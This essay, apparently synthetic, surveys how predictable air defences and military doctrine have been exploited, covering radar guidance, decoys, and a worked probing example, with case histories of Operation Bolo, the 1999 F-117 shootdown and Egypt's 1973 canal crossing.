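# How predictable defences and rigid military doctrine have been exploited in war

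## How a fixed defensive response becomes a weakness

Armed forces prepare standard responses to expected dangers because a crew under attack may have only seconds or minutes to act. An opponent who learns a standard response can provoke it at a convenient moment, overload it, or operate where it does not apply. Many of the best-known cases since 1942 come from air defence, and others come from tank warfare, fighter combat and roadside bombing. When Israel attacked Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in 1982, for example, drones helped provoke the crews into transmitting with their radars.

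### The missile battery and its radars

A surface-to-air missile (SAM) battery is a unit of launchers, radars and crew that shoots at aircraft from the ground. Its search radar sweeps a wide area and shows roughly where aircraft are. Its tracking radar, or fire-control radar, follows a chosen target closely enough to guide a missile to it. The training text *Tracking Radar* explains that the tracking beam is very narrow, so the crew must first point it at the target's general location. The radar then searches a small volume of sky in a prearranged pattern until it finds the target. A command post connects the radars to the launchers.

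*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes the order in which these parts act. The search radar detects an object, and the system calculates its course and speed and checks it against the zones where the battery may fire. The crew consults its rules of engagement. If there are several targets, the command post's computer ranks them by criteria that people programmed beforehand. The launchers then fire when an operator approves or, in automatic mode, unless an operator intervenes.

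Most air defence batteries have to transmit radar signals in order to shoot. An aircraft can often detect the radar first, because it receives the signal directly while the radar receives only the small part that the aircraft reflects. How long the battery must transmit depends on the missile. *Modern Russian and Chinese Integrated Air Defence Systems* (Bronk, 2020) describes three main types. With command guidance, as in the Soviet S-75, the ground radar tracks the target and sends steering corrections to the missile, so it must transmit throughout the launch sequence. With semi-active homing, as in the S-200, the missile steers towards radar energy reflected from the target, so the ground radar must illuminate the target during the last phase of flight. Active homing missiles carry their own small radar. A battery that has them can fire using another unit's radar data and need not guide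 the missile to the end, though this lowers the chance of a hit.

A radar's transmissions can reveal its type and position. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Electronic Combat Systems* (1989), which reprints a 1987 Air Force pamphlet, explains how a receiver measures the length of the pulses, their repetition rate and the antenna's scan pattern, and how analysts identify the type of radar by matching these against files on known radars. Bearings taken from three or more points along an aircraft's route cross at the radar's position. The most direct use of this electronic intelligence is the anti-radiation missile, which homes on the signal of a transmitting radar. A battery that never transmits is hard to find but, in most cases, cannot shoot. Every crew therefore needs a rule, written or unwritten, for when to switch on, and an opponent can learn it.

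### Equipment, doctrine and habit

Some predictability is built into equipment. A tracking radar of the kind in the Air Force pamphlet processes only echoes that arrive within a short window around the expected time. A jammer on the target aircraft can send back a copy of the radar's pulse, stronger than the true echo, and then delay each new copy slightly more than the last. The window follows the stronger signal and slides off the aircraft, even though the circuit is working as designed.

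Software rules that people write in advance, known as hand-coded logic, can fail in a similar way. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the US Army's Patriot missile system and calls its automatic engagement rules "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

Doctrine is the standard way a force is taught to respond to a given situation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Publications* describes it as what is "taught, believed, and advocated as to what is right". Its most compact form is the drill, which the U.S. Army's *Battle Drills* (2014) defines as a collective action that soldiers carry out rapidly "without applying a deliberate decision-making process". The U.S. Army's *Training Battalions to Fight and Win in LSCO*, an article on large-scale combat, recommends drills for moments when the tempo leaves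 no time to plan. This is a good reason to have drills, but doctrine is hard to keep secret because every new crew has to learn it and armies publish much of it.

Crews form habits that nobody ordered, such as taking the same route home, patrolling at the same hour, or trusting a screen that has usually been right. Hawley's account of Patriot shows how habit and training can reinforce each other. Hawley writes that after the 1991 Gulf War, self-congratulation in the US Army led to complacency and then to unwarranted reliance on the automatic mode, while training that rewarded rote drills left operators as brittle as the software. Habit may be the hardest of these sources to correct from inside, because it isn't in any manual and nobody is responsible for revising it.

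Most of the historical cases involve people following rules rather than machines acting alone. The US Army fielded Patriot in 1984 and first used its automatic mode in combat in 1991. By Hawley's account, it was among the first American tactical systems able to apply lethal force with little direct human oversight. The difference matters because people can refuse to follow a rule. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, uses the term "behavioral hacking" for the exploitation of predictable behaviour and argues that humans have some inherent resistance to it. Its example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Doctrine required him to report an attack, but he judged that a real first strike would not consist of only five missiles and correctly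 reported a malfunction.

One officer's good judgement is weak evidence for a general rule, and CNAS also describes a case in which an operator failed to catch a system's mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The operator, whose approval the system needed, accepted the classification, and the battery shot down the aircraft, killing its crew. No enemy had induced the error, but the case suggests that a human decision-maker is a safeguard only if training and command allow that person to question the system.

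### From observation to adaptation

Attackers usually exploit a fixed response in steps that form an exploitation cycle. They observe the defence, infer a rule from its behaviour, test the rule, exploit it, and then face any changes the defender makes.

An attacker can begin observing a defence in peacetime by flying aircraft along a border to record radar signals. Inferring the defence's rules is harder, because different rules can produce the same record. A battery that stayed silent as an aircraft passed may have had orders to hide, a broken generator, or a crew that never saw the aircraft. An attacker who needs to know which must run a probe, an action taken mainly to see how a defence responds. The Air Force pamphlet makes a related point about combat, where the presence of attacking forces provokes reactions that anyone listening can pick up.

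When an attacker exploits a defender's rule, the defender learns that the rule was known, at least if somebody survives to report it and is believed. The pamphlet describes the history of aircraft countermeasures as largely one of "repeated reactions", most of them hurried. Defenders also react. Bronk notes that Serbian crews in 1999 kept their missiles camouflaged much of the time and fired only when conditions favoured them, and that Syrian crews later took a similar approach against Israel. This made the crews much harder to find and plan against, but they gave up much of their ability to keep hostile aircraft out, which had been the purpose of the batteries. An attacker can therefore keep benefiting from an exploit after the defender has dropped the rule behind it.

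### Triggering, saturating, avoiding

The simplest way to exploit a fixed response is to trigger it at a time that suits the attacker. The attacker can do this with a decoy, a cheap object made to look like a real target to a sensor or its operator. The Air Force pamphlet describes decoys that copy the launching aircraft's speed, height and course, and carry reflectors that return an echo about as strong as the aircraft's. Diversionary raids do the same with real aircraft, and work because the defender has to treat every unidentified target as hostile. The defender may reveal a radar's position, waste a missile or send a fighter patrol in the wrong direction.

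Saturation means presenting more targets at once than a defence can handle, and it can work even when the defender understands what is happening. Bronk observes that crews typically launch missiles in pairs to improve the chance of a hit. At that rate, a battery with eight missiles ready runs out after four targets, whether they are bombers or decoys. A radar that must steer each missile to its target can also handle only so many engagements at once. Automation raises that limit. Hawley accepts that human operators could not cope with a mass attack by ballistic missiles, and he traces Patriot's automatic mode partly to that problem. But automation also makes the defence more predictable, because the crew hands more of the decision to rules fixed beforehand.

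The attacker can also act where the response does not reach. Radar waves travel nearly in straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides low aircraft. By the usual approximation, a radar with its antenna 10 m above flat ground can see an aircraft at 10,000 m from about 425 km away, if it is powerful enough, but one at 60 m only from about 45 km. Hills shorten the distance further. According to the pamphlet, avoidance also has limits, because modern missiles have made flying over a defence practically impossible and many targets lie deep inside defended areas. Bronk describes networks that close some of the low-altitude gaps by passing radar data from one battery to another. A gap can also be an hour when nobody is on watch, or a type of target that the rules of engagement do not cover.

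### Finding a threshold with six probes

An invented example shows how few observations an attacker may need to work out a rigid rule. A battery switches on its radar whenever a fast target comes within a fixed distance, somewhere between 0 and 64 km, that the attacker does not know. In each probe, the attacker flies a drone to a chosen point, turns it back, and learns only whether the radar came on. If the true threshold is 41.5 km and the attacker always sends the drone to the middle of the remaining interval, the search goes as follows.

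| Probe | Drone turns back at | Radar | Threshold must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 km | on | 32 and 64 km |
| 2 | 48 km | silent | 32 and 48 km |
| 3 | 40 km | on | 40 and 48 km |
| 4 | 44 km | silent | 40 and 44 km |
| 5 | 42 km | silent | 40 and 42 km |
| 6 | 41 km | on | 41 and 42 km |

Six probes are enough because each answer halves the interval and 64 is 2<sup>6</sup>. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives the general rule that, with 2<sup>m</sup> possible positions, each answer supplies one of the m binary digits that fix the threshold. Doubling the range to 128 km would require only one more probe. An attacker who could also record when the defence switched on could find the distance in a single pass by flying one drone straight in.

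Errors make the search much more expensive. Suppose that one answer in ten is wrong, perhaps because the receiver missed a signal or the crew switched on for some other reason. The chance that all six answers are right falls to 53 per cent. Flying each probe three times and taking the majority raises it to 84 per cent, at a cost of 18 flights. Cleverer methods keep a running probability for every distance and probe where the probability divides evenly. For these, *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) gives a benchmark, which for errors equally likely in both directions is

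log<sub>2</sub> n ÷ (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p).

Here n is the number of possible intervals, p is the chance of a wrong answer, and H(p) measures the uncertainty that a wrong answer introduces. For 64 intervals, the result is about 11 probes when 10 per cent of answers are wrong and about 22 when 20 per cent are. At 50 per cent, the answers carry no information, so no number of probes is enough.

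Deliberate silence is worse for the attacker than random error. If the crew holds its radar off during the first probe, at 32 km, the attacker concludes that the threshold is shorter and searches the wrong half. The next probes, at 16, 24, 28, 30 and 31 km, all bring the radar on, so the attacker settles on a figure between 31 and 32 km, which is consistent with every answer. The attacker then sends aircraft past at 35 km, believing they are outside the threshold, when they are more than 6 km inside it. Repeating the first probe would expose a single trick, but not a standing policy of ignoring lone drones. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) discusses a related problem, in which the source of the answers may lie or abstain, possibly more often near the threshold. A crew that hesitates over borderline targets would behave like this, and would make the last few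 probes the least reliable.

The crew can also pick a new threshold at random each night, between 30 and 50 km. Answers from different nights then conflict, and the attacker can learn the range of distances but not that night's threshold. But waiting until a target flying at 300 metres per second is 30 km away, instead of 50 km, gives the defender 67 seconds less warning. Radar designers face a similar choice. According to the Air Force pamphlet, a radar can change frequency at predetermined times or at random intervals, and only the random changes leave no timetable for an opponent to learn.

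### The kinds of evidence

The evidence from real contests is very uneven in quality. Reconstructed engagements follow one ambush or battle in detail, using records and participants' accounts, but historians tend to reconstruct the memorable successes, so these cases cannot show how often similar plans failed. Campaign records count sorties and losses over months or years, but tactics, equipment and crew experience usually changed together, so it is hard to credit any one of them. Deliberately provoking live defences shows directly how they react, though according to the Air Force pamphlet, a country usually operates fewer radars in peacetime than in war.

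Reports from recent wars come largely from the combatants, who have reasons to exaggerate, and their claims can remain disputed for years. Hawley cites a long controversy over how many Iraqi missiles the Patriot system stopped in 1991. Experiments with learned systems, which learn their responses in training instead of following hand-coded logic, can be repeated exactly, but an attacker in a simulation can probe thousands of times without losing an aircraft or alerting anyone.

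## Two ambushes built on the enemy's routine: Operation Bolo and the F-117 shootdown

In January 1967, American fighter crews over North Vietnam disguised themselves as a bombing raid because they knew how the defenders usually responded to one. In March 1999, a Serbian missile crew shot down an American stealth aircraft on the fourth consecutive night that these aircraft had flown much the same route. Participants on both sides have described these fights, and their accounts conflict often enough that the popular version of each needs checking.

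### How North Vietnam chose its targets

From March 1965 to November 1968, the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. The US Air Force sent F-105 Thunderchiefs, fighter-bombers that could do little against a fighter while carrying bombs, and placed groups of F-4 Phantoms among them at intervals of about five minutes. The F-4s also carried bombs, but could drop them and fight. North Vietnam had a small number of MiG-21s, light and fast fighters with heat-seeking missiles. It relied on ground-controlled interception, in which controllers at a radar station direct pilots to their targets by radio, so the controllers could choose which group of Americans the MiGs would meet.

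They had reason to be choosy. Porter (1967), in *Air Tactics Against NVN Air/Ground Defenses*, a report the US Air Force kept secret at the time, describes how older MiG-17s surprised a flight of F-105s in April 1965 and shot down two. In July, MiG-17s fought four F-4s and lost two aircraft. After that, Porter writes, the MiGs went back to patrolling around Hanoi and Haiphong and fled when challenged, and American crews rarely saw one for six months.

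The MiGs became much more active in late 1966 because American F-105s had begun to carry a jamming pod, the QRC-160, as Walter Boyne recounts in Air Force Magazine (1998). The pod disrupted the radars that directed the missiles and anti-aircraft guns, so the defenders relied more on their fighters. A MiG-21 pilot would come up behind a formation, fire and leave. Even if he missed, his attack succeeded if an F-105 pilot dropped his bombs early to escape. According to Antuña's *Operation BOLO Research Paper*, the MiG-21s shot down two F-105s in December and made 20 per cent of all strike sorties jettison their bombs.

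The controllers relied on American habits to pick out the F-105s. In *OPERATION BOLO*, a commentary, the US Air Force historian Halvorsen says that analysts in Hanoi had become expert at telling F-105s from F-4s by their radio frequencies and call signs. Antuña adds the signal of the pods, which only the F-105s carried, and the unchanging routes, speeds and spacing. When cloud was thick enough to spoil the Americans' bombing, the controllers often kept the MiGs on the ground. In effect, they launched the MiGs when a formation sounded and flew like F-105s and the weather was clear enough for bombing.

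### Fighters dressed as bombers

Colonel Robin Olds, who commanded the 8th Tactical Fighter Wing at Ubon in Thailand, wanted to destroy the MiGs, but American rules forbade attacks on their airfields, so he had to get them into the air. From 13 December 1966, Olds and a few of his officers planned a mission in which F-4s without bombs would look and sound like an ordinary F-105 raid. General William Momyer, the commander of Seventh Air Force, approved the plan unchanged on 22 December.

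On 2 January the F-4s took the F-105s' route and altitude and imitated their radio chatter. They flew at 480 knots as far as the Red River, then sped up to 540 and spread out to about 1,500 feet apart, a formation that combined the jamming of all the pods. The wing had the pods on loan for only seven days, and ground crews had to reinforce the casings because the F-4's braces gripped them in different places.

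The disguise was imperfect. Antuña notes that the pods arrived the night before, so nobody had checked whether they gave off the same signal under an F-4, and that the crews had no time to practise the F-105s' formation. Halvorsen writes that Olds decided to use the F-105s' call signs, but according to Air Force Magazine, the flights were named after cars, such as Ford, Rambler and, for the leader, Olds, and Olds was dismayed because he had wanted names that resembled the F-105s'. Halvorsen lists the car names too, so the imitation was probably incomplete, and the controllers either missed the difference or ignored it.

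The other half of the plan was to trap the MiGs in the air. Olds's officers estimated that a MiG could stay up for about 55 minutes if it got into a fight. Seven flights of F-4s from Ubon would arrive over the MiG bases at five-minute intervals. Five more flights, from Da Nang in South Vietnam, would come in from the east, orbit the airfields and block the route to China. The MiGs would then have to fight or run out of fuel. American pilots normally had to identify a target by eye before firing, but the first three flights were allowed to skip this because for a few minutes they would know where every friendly aircraft was.

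Olds also had help from radio intelligence, which most accounts leave out. Trevithick's *Spies Helped the U.S. Air Force* draws on a declassified Air Force history to describe two C-130 aircraft that orbited over the Gulf of Tonkin. Linguists on board listened to the defenders' radio so that Olds could turn back if Hanoi saw through the ruse. The National Security Agency controlled the aircraft, but the Air Force did not tell the agency how it was using them.

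### What the weather spoiled

Olds reached the MiG base at Phuc Yen on schedule but found no MiGs, only solid cloud below him with tops at about 7,000 feet. Their controllers had held the MiGs back for about 15 minutes because of the weather. Antuña faults the planning here: each flight had five minutes in the target area, and the schedule did not allow for the time the controllers would need to notice the raid, decide and act. Olds flew on, turned back over the airfield and then, with the second flight due, withdrew permission to fire at unidentified aircraft. The first MiGs came up through the cloud as that flight arrived.

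In about 12 minutes, 12 F-4s fought 14 MiGs and claimed seven of them, without loss. The last four flights from Ubon arrived after the fight was over. According to Air Force Magazine, the Da Nang force checked the weather from a point off Haiphong and stayed out. Two official summaries, the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *OPERATION BOLO* and the LeMay Center's *March Doctrine Paragon* (2025), describe the Da Nang force as if it had blocked the MiGs as planned. The magazine's account is more detailed and better explains how the surviving MiGs could disappear so suddenly.

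The cloud that ruined the trap may have helped the disguise. A MiG pilot climbing through it could not see the F-4s until he was nearly among them, and relied on his controller to tell him what he would find. Trevithick reports that the linguists heard one pilot protest, "You briefed us to expect F-105s!" That is better evidence that the disguise worked than anything the planners said afterwards, because it comes from the deceived side at the moment of discovery.

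The number of aircraft shot down is less certain. Wikiwand's *Operation Bolo* gives the Vietnamese figure as five MiG-21s and lists a construction number for each. The American crews had seen their missiles strike, but they were fighting above solid cloud and could not see whether the aircraft crashed. Five is probably nearer the truth than the American figure of seven, although an air force can have reasons to understate its losses. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, one of the pilots shot down was Nguyen Van Coc, who survived to become North Vietnam's top-scoring ace.

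The common claim that Bolo destroyed half of the MiG-21 force also depends on the size of that force. Seven losses out of an estimated 16 aircraft is 44 per cent. Five losses out of 25, the upper end of a Pentagon estimate that Trevithick cites, is 20 per cent.

### The second ruse and the MiGs' recovery

Within days the Americans exploited another habit. After Bolo the MiGs had attacked a reconnaissance aircraft, so on 5 January two armed F-4s imitated a typical reconnaissance mission, flying so close together that they would appear on radar as a single aircraft. No MiGs attacked that day, but when the F-4s repeated the flight on 6 January, four MiGs attacked and the F-4s shot down two. The first failure had not been enough evidence to conclude that the tactic no longer worked.

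The MiG-21s then stood down for three months, according to Air Force Magazine, while the LeMay Center says Bolo stopped their attacks for four. North Vietnam used the time to retrain its pilots and, according to Trevithick, completely revise its procedures. On 23 August, according to Wikiwand's *Action of 23 August 1967*, ten North Vietnamese fighters met 52 American aircraft under Olds's command and destroyed three, while only one of the North Vietnamese fighters was damaged.

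Predictability probably decided whether Bolo would lead to a battle, but it explains less about the score. MiGs sometimes attacked F-4s, and the LeMay Center counts three F-4s among their victims in the weeks before Olds took command in September 1966. But by the end of that year, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, their pilots started a fight only when they had a clear advantage, and F-4s openly looking for MiGs would have offered them none. Of the 14 crew members who made the seven claims, only one had ever seen a MiG in air combat, and the first three missiles that Olds fired all failed to guide. The Americans won with inexperienced crews and unreliable missiles partly because they were waiting above the cloud for pilots who expected heavily loaded bombers.

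### The night of 27 March 1999

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to make Serbian forces end their campaign in Kosovo. Its aircraft included the American F-117, a stealth jet whose flat, angled surfaces reflect most of a radar's energy away from it. F-117s had attacked Baghdad throughout the 1991 Gulf War without a loss.

In his museum lecture *The Unthinkable, the Unimaginable Happened*, the F-117 pilot Lieutenant Colonel Dale Zelko recalls weather so bad that NATO cancelled every other strike package that night. Eight F-117s went in on their own. Zelko refuelled over Hungary, flew down along the Romanian border and crossed Belgrade from east to west. About a minute and a half after bombing his target he turned north-west, and as he rolled out of the turn he saw two missiles come up through a low layer of cloud. By his account, the first passed just over him and the second hit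 his aircraft.

The 3rd battalion of Serbia's 250th air defence brigade, under Lieutenant Colonel Zoltan Dani, fired the SA-3, a missile that had entered service in 1961, according to StrategyPage's *How to Take Down an F-117* (2005). The SA-3 uses command guidance, so the tracking radar had to transmit until the missile reached its target.

The fullest Serbian account is *Shooting Down the Stealth Fighter* by Mihajlovic (2024), who also wrote a book with the battalion's deputy commander, Djordje Anicic. On the afternoon of the shootdown, Anicic had orders to take a transmitter that imitated a tracking radar to three empty sites, so that NATO would mark batteries there and steer around them. The battalion kept its real radars off. In the evening a technical officer repaired a fault in the P-18 search radar, and by 20:15 the crew was at its highest state of readiness.

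The P-18 then showed a target 23 km away. When the target had closed to about 15 km, Dani ordered the tracking radar on. The operators could not get the target into their crosshairs, and after ten seconds Anicic ordered the radar off. A second attempt also failed. On the third, after five or six seconds, a sergeant working the handwheels caught the target, and the crew fired two missiles at a range of 13 km. According to Mihajlovic, the first missile hit and the second lost guidance, the reverse of what the pilot remembers.

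He says the whole engagement lasted 23 seconds, a figure writers often repeat. It can only cover the last search and the missile's flight of about 15 seconds, because the first search alone had taken ten. The crew limited themselves to 27 seconds, the time they expected an American anti-radiation missile to take to reach them. Dani's own version is less precise. The National Interest's *How America's F-117 Stealth Fighter Was Blown Out of the Sky* describes his battery transmitting several times for 20 seconds each, which would have been much riskier.

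### Weighing the explanations

American studies partly blame the shootdown on repeated routes. Lambeth (2002), in *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge*, an extract from his book for the research institute RAND, reports that the F-117s had used more or less the same transit routes for four nights because NATO's commander had banned flights over Bosnia. Lambeth calls this an alleged error, and his caution is justified because the Air Force had not released its findings and he was relying largely on press reports. A history from the US Air Force Materiel Command also lists known flight paths among the causes.

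Mihajlovic rejects the idea that the Serbs had worked out a flight pattern. He says a Serbian electronic intelligence unit identified at least five F-117s that evening and told the operations centre at 19:58, but nobody told the missile battalions, and Dani's crew did not know what kind of aircraft they were shooting at. The regular timing of the raids may have helped the Serbs more than the regular route did. According to Mihajlovic, the air-raid alarm had usually sounded at around 20:00 on the previous nights, and the brigade had its crews ready at about that hour, once it heard that NATO aircraft were gathering north of Belgrade. At 250 metres per second, a plausible speed for an F-117, an aircraft 23 km away would reach the battery in about 90 seconds, so a crew on its normal 15 minutes' notice would have missed it.

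Human observers could give the same kind of warning. Lambeth has no doubt that spotters in Italy reported the take-off from Aviano air base. StrategyPage says Dani had a network of spies and lookouts, and Mihajlovic says radio amateurs gave the battalion its first notice of the target. None of these observers could have told the crew where to point a narrow tracking beam.

The battalion needed the P-18 radar for that. It works at wavelengths of metres instead of centimetres, where the F-117's shaping matters much less. Mihajlovic says that an ordinary P-18 can detect stealth aircraft, and he calls the popular story that Dani had modified the radar Serbian propaganda. Lambeth reports that former F-117 pilots and industry experts in America partly agree, accepting that low-frequency radars can detect the aircraft from the side or from directly below. NATO had tried to destroy three radars of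 this type but had bombed the wrong points within the sites.

A turn may also have made the F-117 easier to detect. Specialists at Lockheed Martin, its manufacturer, said that an ordinary turn could increase its radar cross-section, the measure of how large it appears to a radar, by a factor of 100 or more. Detection range grows with the fourth root of the cross-section, so a hundredfold increase roughly triples the range. Zelko recalled that he had just been turning when he saw the missiles, and the Serbian operators recalled a very large echo. The two accounts fit together well, though both rely on memory.

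### The missing escort

Leaving the F-117 unprotected is the best-attested American mistake, because the general responsible admitted it. NATO strikes normally had support from EA-6B Prowlers, which jammed radars, and F-16CJs, which carried anti-radiation missiles. Lambeth reports that on 27 March the F-16CJs had left before the attack, and the one Prowler was 80 to 100 miles away and badly placed to jam the radar that mattered. Simpson's *Stealth Down* traces this to Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign. Short agreed to move the supporting aircraft to deal with another threat, reasoning that F-117s had managed alone over Iraq. He later accepted the main responsibility for the loss.

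An F-16CJ might not have saved Zelko once the missiles were in the air. Lambeth cites a report that F-16CJs invariably took longer to detect a launch and fire back than the Serbian missile took to arrive. Their value lay in making missile crews afraid to transmit at all. *The Night They Saved Vega 31* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) describes how, during Zelko's rescue that night, a missile site began searching for the aircraft overhead and went silent after an F-16CJ fired at it. Earlier that night, Dani's crew had switched on their tracking radar three times with nobody firing at them.

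Short transmissions and frequent moves explain how the battalion survived the war better than they explain how it hit the F-117. No anti-radiation missiles were nearby that evening, so the crew could have safely transmitted for longer, though they had no way of knowing it. Sandboxx, a military news site, describes a crew that trained to pack up in under 90 minutes and moved often, a lesson Dani drew from Syria's losses in 1982. But Dani himself says in Telegraf.rs' *How I took down the "invisible" NATO plane* (2017) that the battery was at Simanovci from 24 to 27 March, laying cables and keeping its radars off, so radar silence hid it on this occasion rather than movement.

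Afterwards General Michael Ryan, the head of the US Air Force, had pilots who flew the F-117 over Serbia rewrite its tactics. Simpson adds that the service began to share details of the aircraft's weaknesses, previously kept secret from them, with the units that needed them. F-16CJs warned later F-117 missions of missile launches. Even so, according to The War Zone's *Yes, Serbian Air Defenses Did Hit Another F-117 During Operation Allied Force*, the Serbs damaged a second F-117 on a night when an F-16CJ pilot had called out the launch.

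### How much the routine mattered in each case

In 1967 the Americans used their own routine as bait. They chose the day, the place and nearly everything the controllers would observe. They tried a variant on 5 and 6 January, and it worked on the second attempt. The Serbs in 1999 had much less control. They could choose where to wait and when to transmit, but they also needed a newly repaired radar to work, the escorts to be elsewhere, and a target to come within about 15 km.

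The F-117s had flown similar routes on the three earlier nights and come home, so the route cannot explain the loss by itself, though it may have brought an F-117 so close to Dani's battery. Two things had changed by the time of the loss: the escorts had gone, and Dani's battalion, silent since the first day, had received an order at 18:00 to switch on its radars. Later figures also suggest that the route alone was not enough. The Serbian intelligence unit identified 279 F-117 sorties over the whole campaign, and Serbian missiles are known to have hit two of the aircraft. But NATO changed its tactics after the first hit, so most of those sorties are weak evidence about the original habit.

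Predictability was therefore the main cause of the battle in 1967 and at most a contributing cause of the loss in 1999, when the lack of an escort probably mattered more. B-52 crews over Hanoi in December 1972 also suffered from flying repeated routes. Pilots could not always avoid being predictable. In 1967, geography and the rules of engagement left the F-105s few ways into North Vietnam, and in 1999 the ban on crossing Bosnia similarly limited the F-117s' routes.

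## Egypt's use of Israeli armour and air doctrine in October 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to recover land they had lost in the Six Day War of June 1967. The Egyptian army crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai and for three days defeated nearly every counterattack. The Egyptian plan depended on how a whole army and air force would respond to an invasion, whereas Operation Bolo had depended on what a few controllers would do in an hour.

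### What Israel took from 1967

In 1967 the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground, and armoured brigades crossed the Sinai in four days with little or no accompanying infantry. In *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a US Army study, Gawrych traces Israel's 1973 doctrine to that success. The general staff converted infantry brigades to armour and left the remaining mechanised infantry to mop up. It neglected artillery because it expected aircraft to act as "flying artillery". According to Blumberg, the air force received half of the defence budget after 1967 and the tank corps 30 per cent.

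Both sides may have misread the 1967 war. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) finds that aircraft destroyed too few armoured vehicles to affect the outcome, although the shock of unopposed air attack hastened the Arab collapse. Israel concluded that its air force could do almost anything, while Egypt blamed its defeat on that air force alone. Egypt's mistake did less harm because it led Egypt to build one of the world's densest belts of anti-aircraft missiles and guns.

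Israel held the Bar-Lev Line, a chain of small forts along the canal. Under a plan named Dovecote, a forward brigade of 110 tanks would drive to prepared firing positions on the bank as soon as the Egyptians attacked, while two more brigades stood ready to reinforce it and counterattack. The Egyptians had already seen a similar response during the border fighting of 1969 and 1970, when tank crews learned to rush to the forts, as recalled by Major General Avraham Adan, who commanded an Israeli division in 1973. Egyptian planners allowed for tank companies and battalions to arrive within 15 to 30 minutes in the worst case, and a full brigade within two hours.

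### A crossing planned around the counterattack

President Anwar Sadat wanted to break a diplomatic stalemate and told his commanders that holding even ten centimetres of the Sinai would help him. Because this aim was so modest, the planners could keep the advance within range of their missiles. By Gawrych's figures, the batteries west of the canal covered about 20 km of the Sinai, so the infantry would advance 12 to 15 km and stop. The mountain passes, the obvious next objective, lay 50 to 55 km away. The older SA-2 and SA-3 missiles could not easily follow an advance, because moving a battery took at least nine hours.

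The Egyptian infantry would have to face Israeli tanks for hours before their own tanks arrived. A sand rampart 20 to 25 metres high lined the Israeli bank, and Israeli planners reckoned that the Egyptians would need 24 to 48 hours to break through it and establish a sizeable bridgehead. A young Egyptian officer suggested washing the sand away with pumps, five of which could cut a gap for vehicles in about two hours. The Egyptians used the pumps in training, but the Israelis apparently missed their significance.

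The bombardment began at 14:05 on 6 October, and 15 minutes later the first 8,000 men set out in rubber boats. They bypassed the forts and set up ambushes about a kilometre inland. Some carried the RPG-7, a short-range rocket launcher, and others carried the Sagger, a missile that its operator steers to its target through a trailing wire. Tanks and more Saggers fired across the canal from earth mounds on the Egyptian bank, which the Israelis had taken for observation posts. The first Egyptian tanks crossed about ten hours after the operation began. Five divisions crossed on a broad front with no main effort, and the Israeli headquarters lost hours looking for one.

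Egyptian troops rehearsed scripted orders for every squad and platoon because Egyptian units had improvised badly in the past, according to The National Interest's *What the Arab-Israeli War of 1973 Can Teach Us Today*. Przybyło's Polish study, *Egipskie przygotowania do forsowania Kanału Sueskiego podczas wojny Jom Kippur*, counts Egypt's preparations among the rare examples of exceptionally successful preparation for war.

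The Israeli tanks came forward much as the Egyptian planners had expected. The CIA estimates that about half of the 293 tanks in the Sinai were out of action within 36 hours, while Gawrych writes that the regular division had fallen from 291 tanks to about 100 before midday on 7 October. He attributes most Israeli losses in the first two days to attempts to relieve Israel's forts. The high command had not evacuated the forts in time, the garrisons were calling for help, and Israeli soldiers were taught never to abandon their own.

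### The missing 48 hours

Israel's war plans assumed nearly 48 hours' warning, enough to call up the reserves and attack the missile batteries from the air. The head of military intelligence, Major General Eliyahu Ze'ira, had promised that much warning. His staff also believed that Egypt would not start a major war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight alone.

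Egypt hid its preparations inside its annual autumn manoeuvres, which it had announced well in advance. Units marched to the canal to train and then marched away, leaving some of their men concealed behind the bank. On 4 October the government announced that it was demobilising 20,000 soldiers. Platoon commanders learned of the war only six hours before it started. Israeli intelligence noticed unusually high radio traffic and troop numbers but, because of its assumptions, interpreted them as harmless.

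A false alarm in May 1973 also helped Egypt. Similar Arab activity that month had led Israel to mobilise some reservists at great expense, against the advice of military intelligence. No war followed, so in October senior officers were less inclined to question Ze'ira's assessment. Gawrych does not present the May activity as a deliberate probe, and the CIA thought Egypt might really have been close to war that spring.

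Soon after 04:30 on 6 October, Israeli leaders received definite warning of the attack, but with the wrong time, 18:00. Major General Shmuel Gonen, who commanded the southern front, ordered his tank crews to start moving to their final positions at 16:00, but the Egyptians had crossed the Suez Canal by then.

### The counterattack of 8 October

Lieutenant General David Elazar, the chief of staff, planned a limited attack for 8 October that took the new weapons into account. Adan's 162nd Armoured Division, a reserve formation with 183 tanks, would drive south parallel to the canal and at least 3 km from it, beyond the heaviest concentration of anti-tank weapons. Major General Ariel Sharon's 143rd Division would wait in support. Shortly after midnight Gonen changed the plan. He wanted Adan to approach the forts and prepare to cross to the Egyptian side.

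Adan's attack began with only about 50 tanks, because Gonen held one brigade back for another fight and a second was still on the road. The leading brigade, under Colonel Gabi Amir, had no armoured infantry or mortars with it. The whole division had four self-propelled guns, and the air force was concentrating on the Syrian front. Amir also took a road too far east, missed the Egyptian flank and had to turn and attack head-on.

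At 11:00, while one of Amir's battalions was away refuelling, his other battalion charged the Egyptian 2nd Infantry Division near the Firdan bridge with about 25 tanks. It came within 800 metres of the canal and lost 18 tanks in minutes. At 13:30 the Israelis tried again with parts of two brigades. Heavy fire stopped one battalion, another stayed back to give covering fire, and Lieutenant Colonel Asaf Yaguri's 25 tanks went on alone. Egyptian intelligence had warned the division's commander, who had prepared a killing ground between his two forward brigades. Yaguri's battalion lost 18 tanks, 32 of its men were killed, and the Egyptians captured Yaguri. Sharon's division spent much of the day driving south on Gonen's orders and then coming back.

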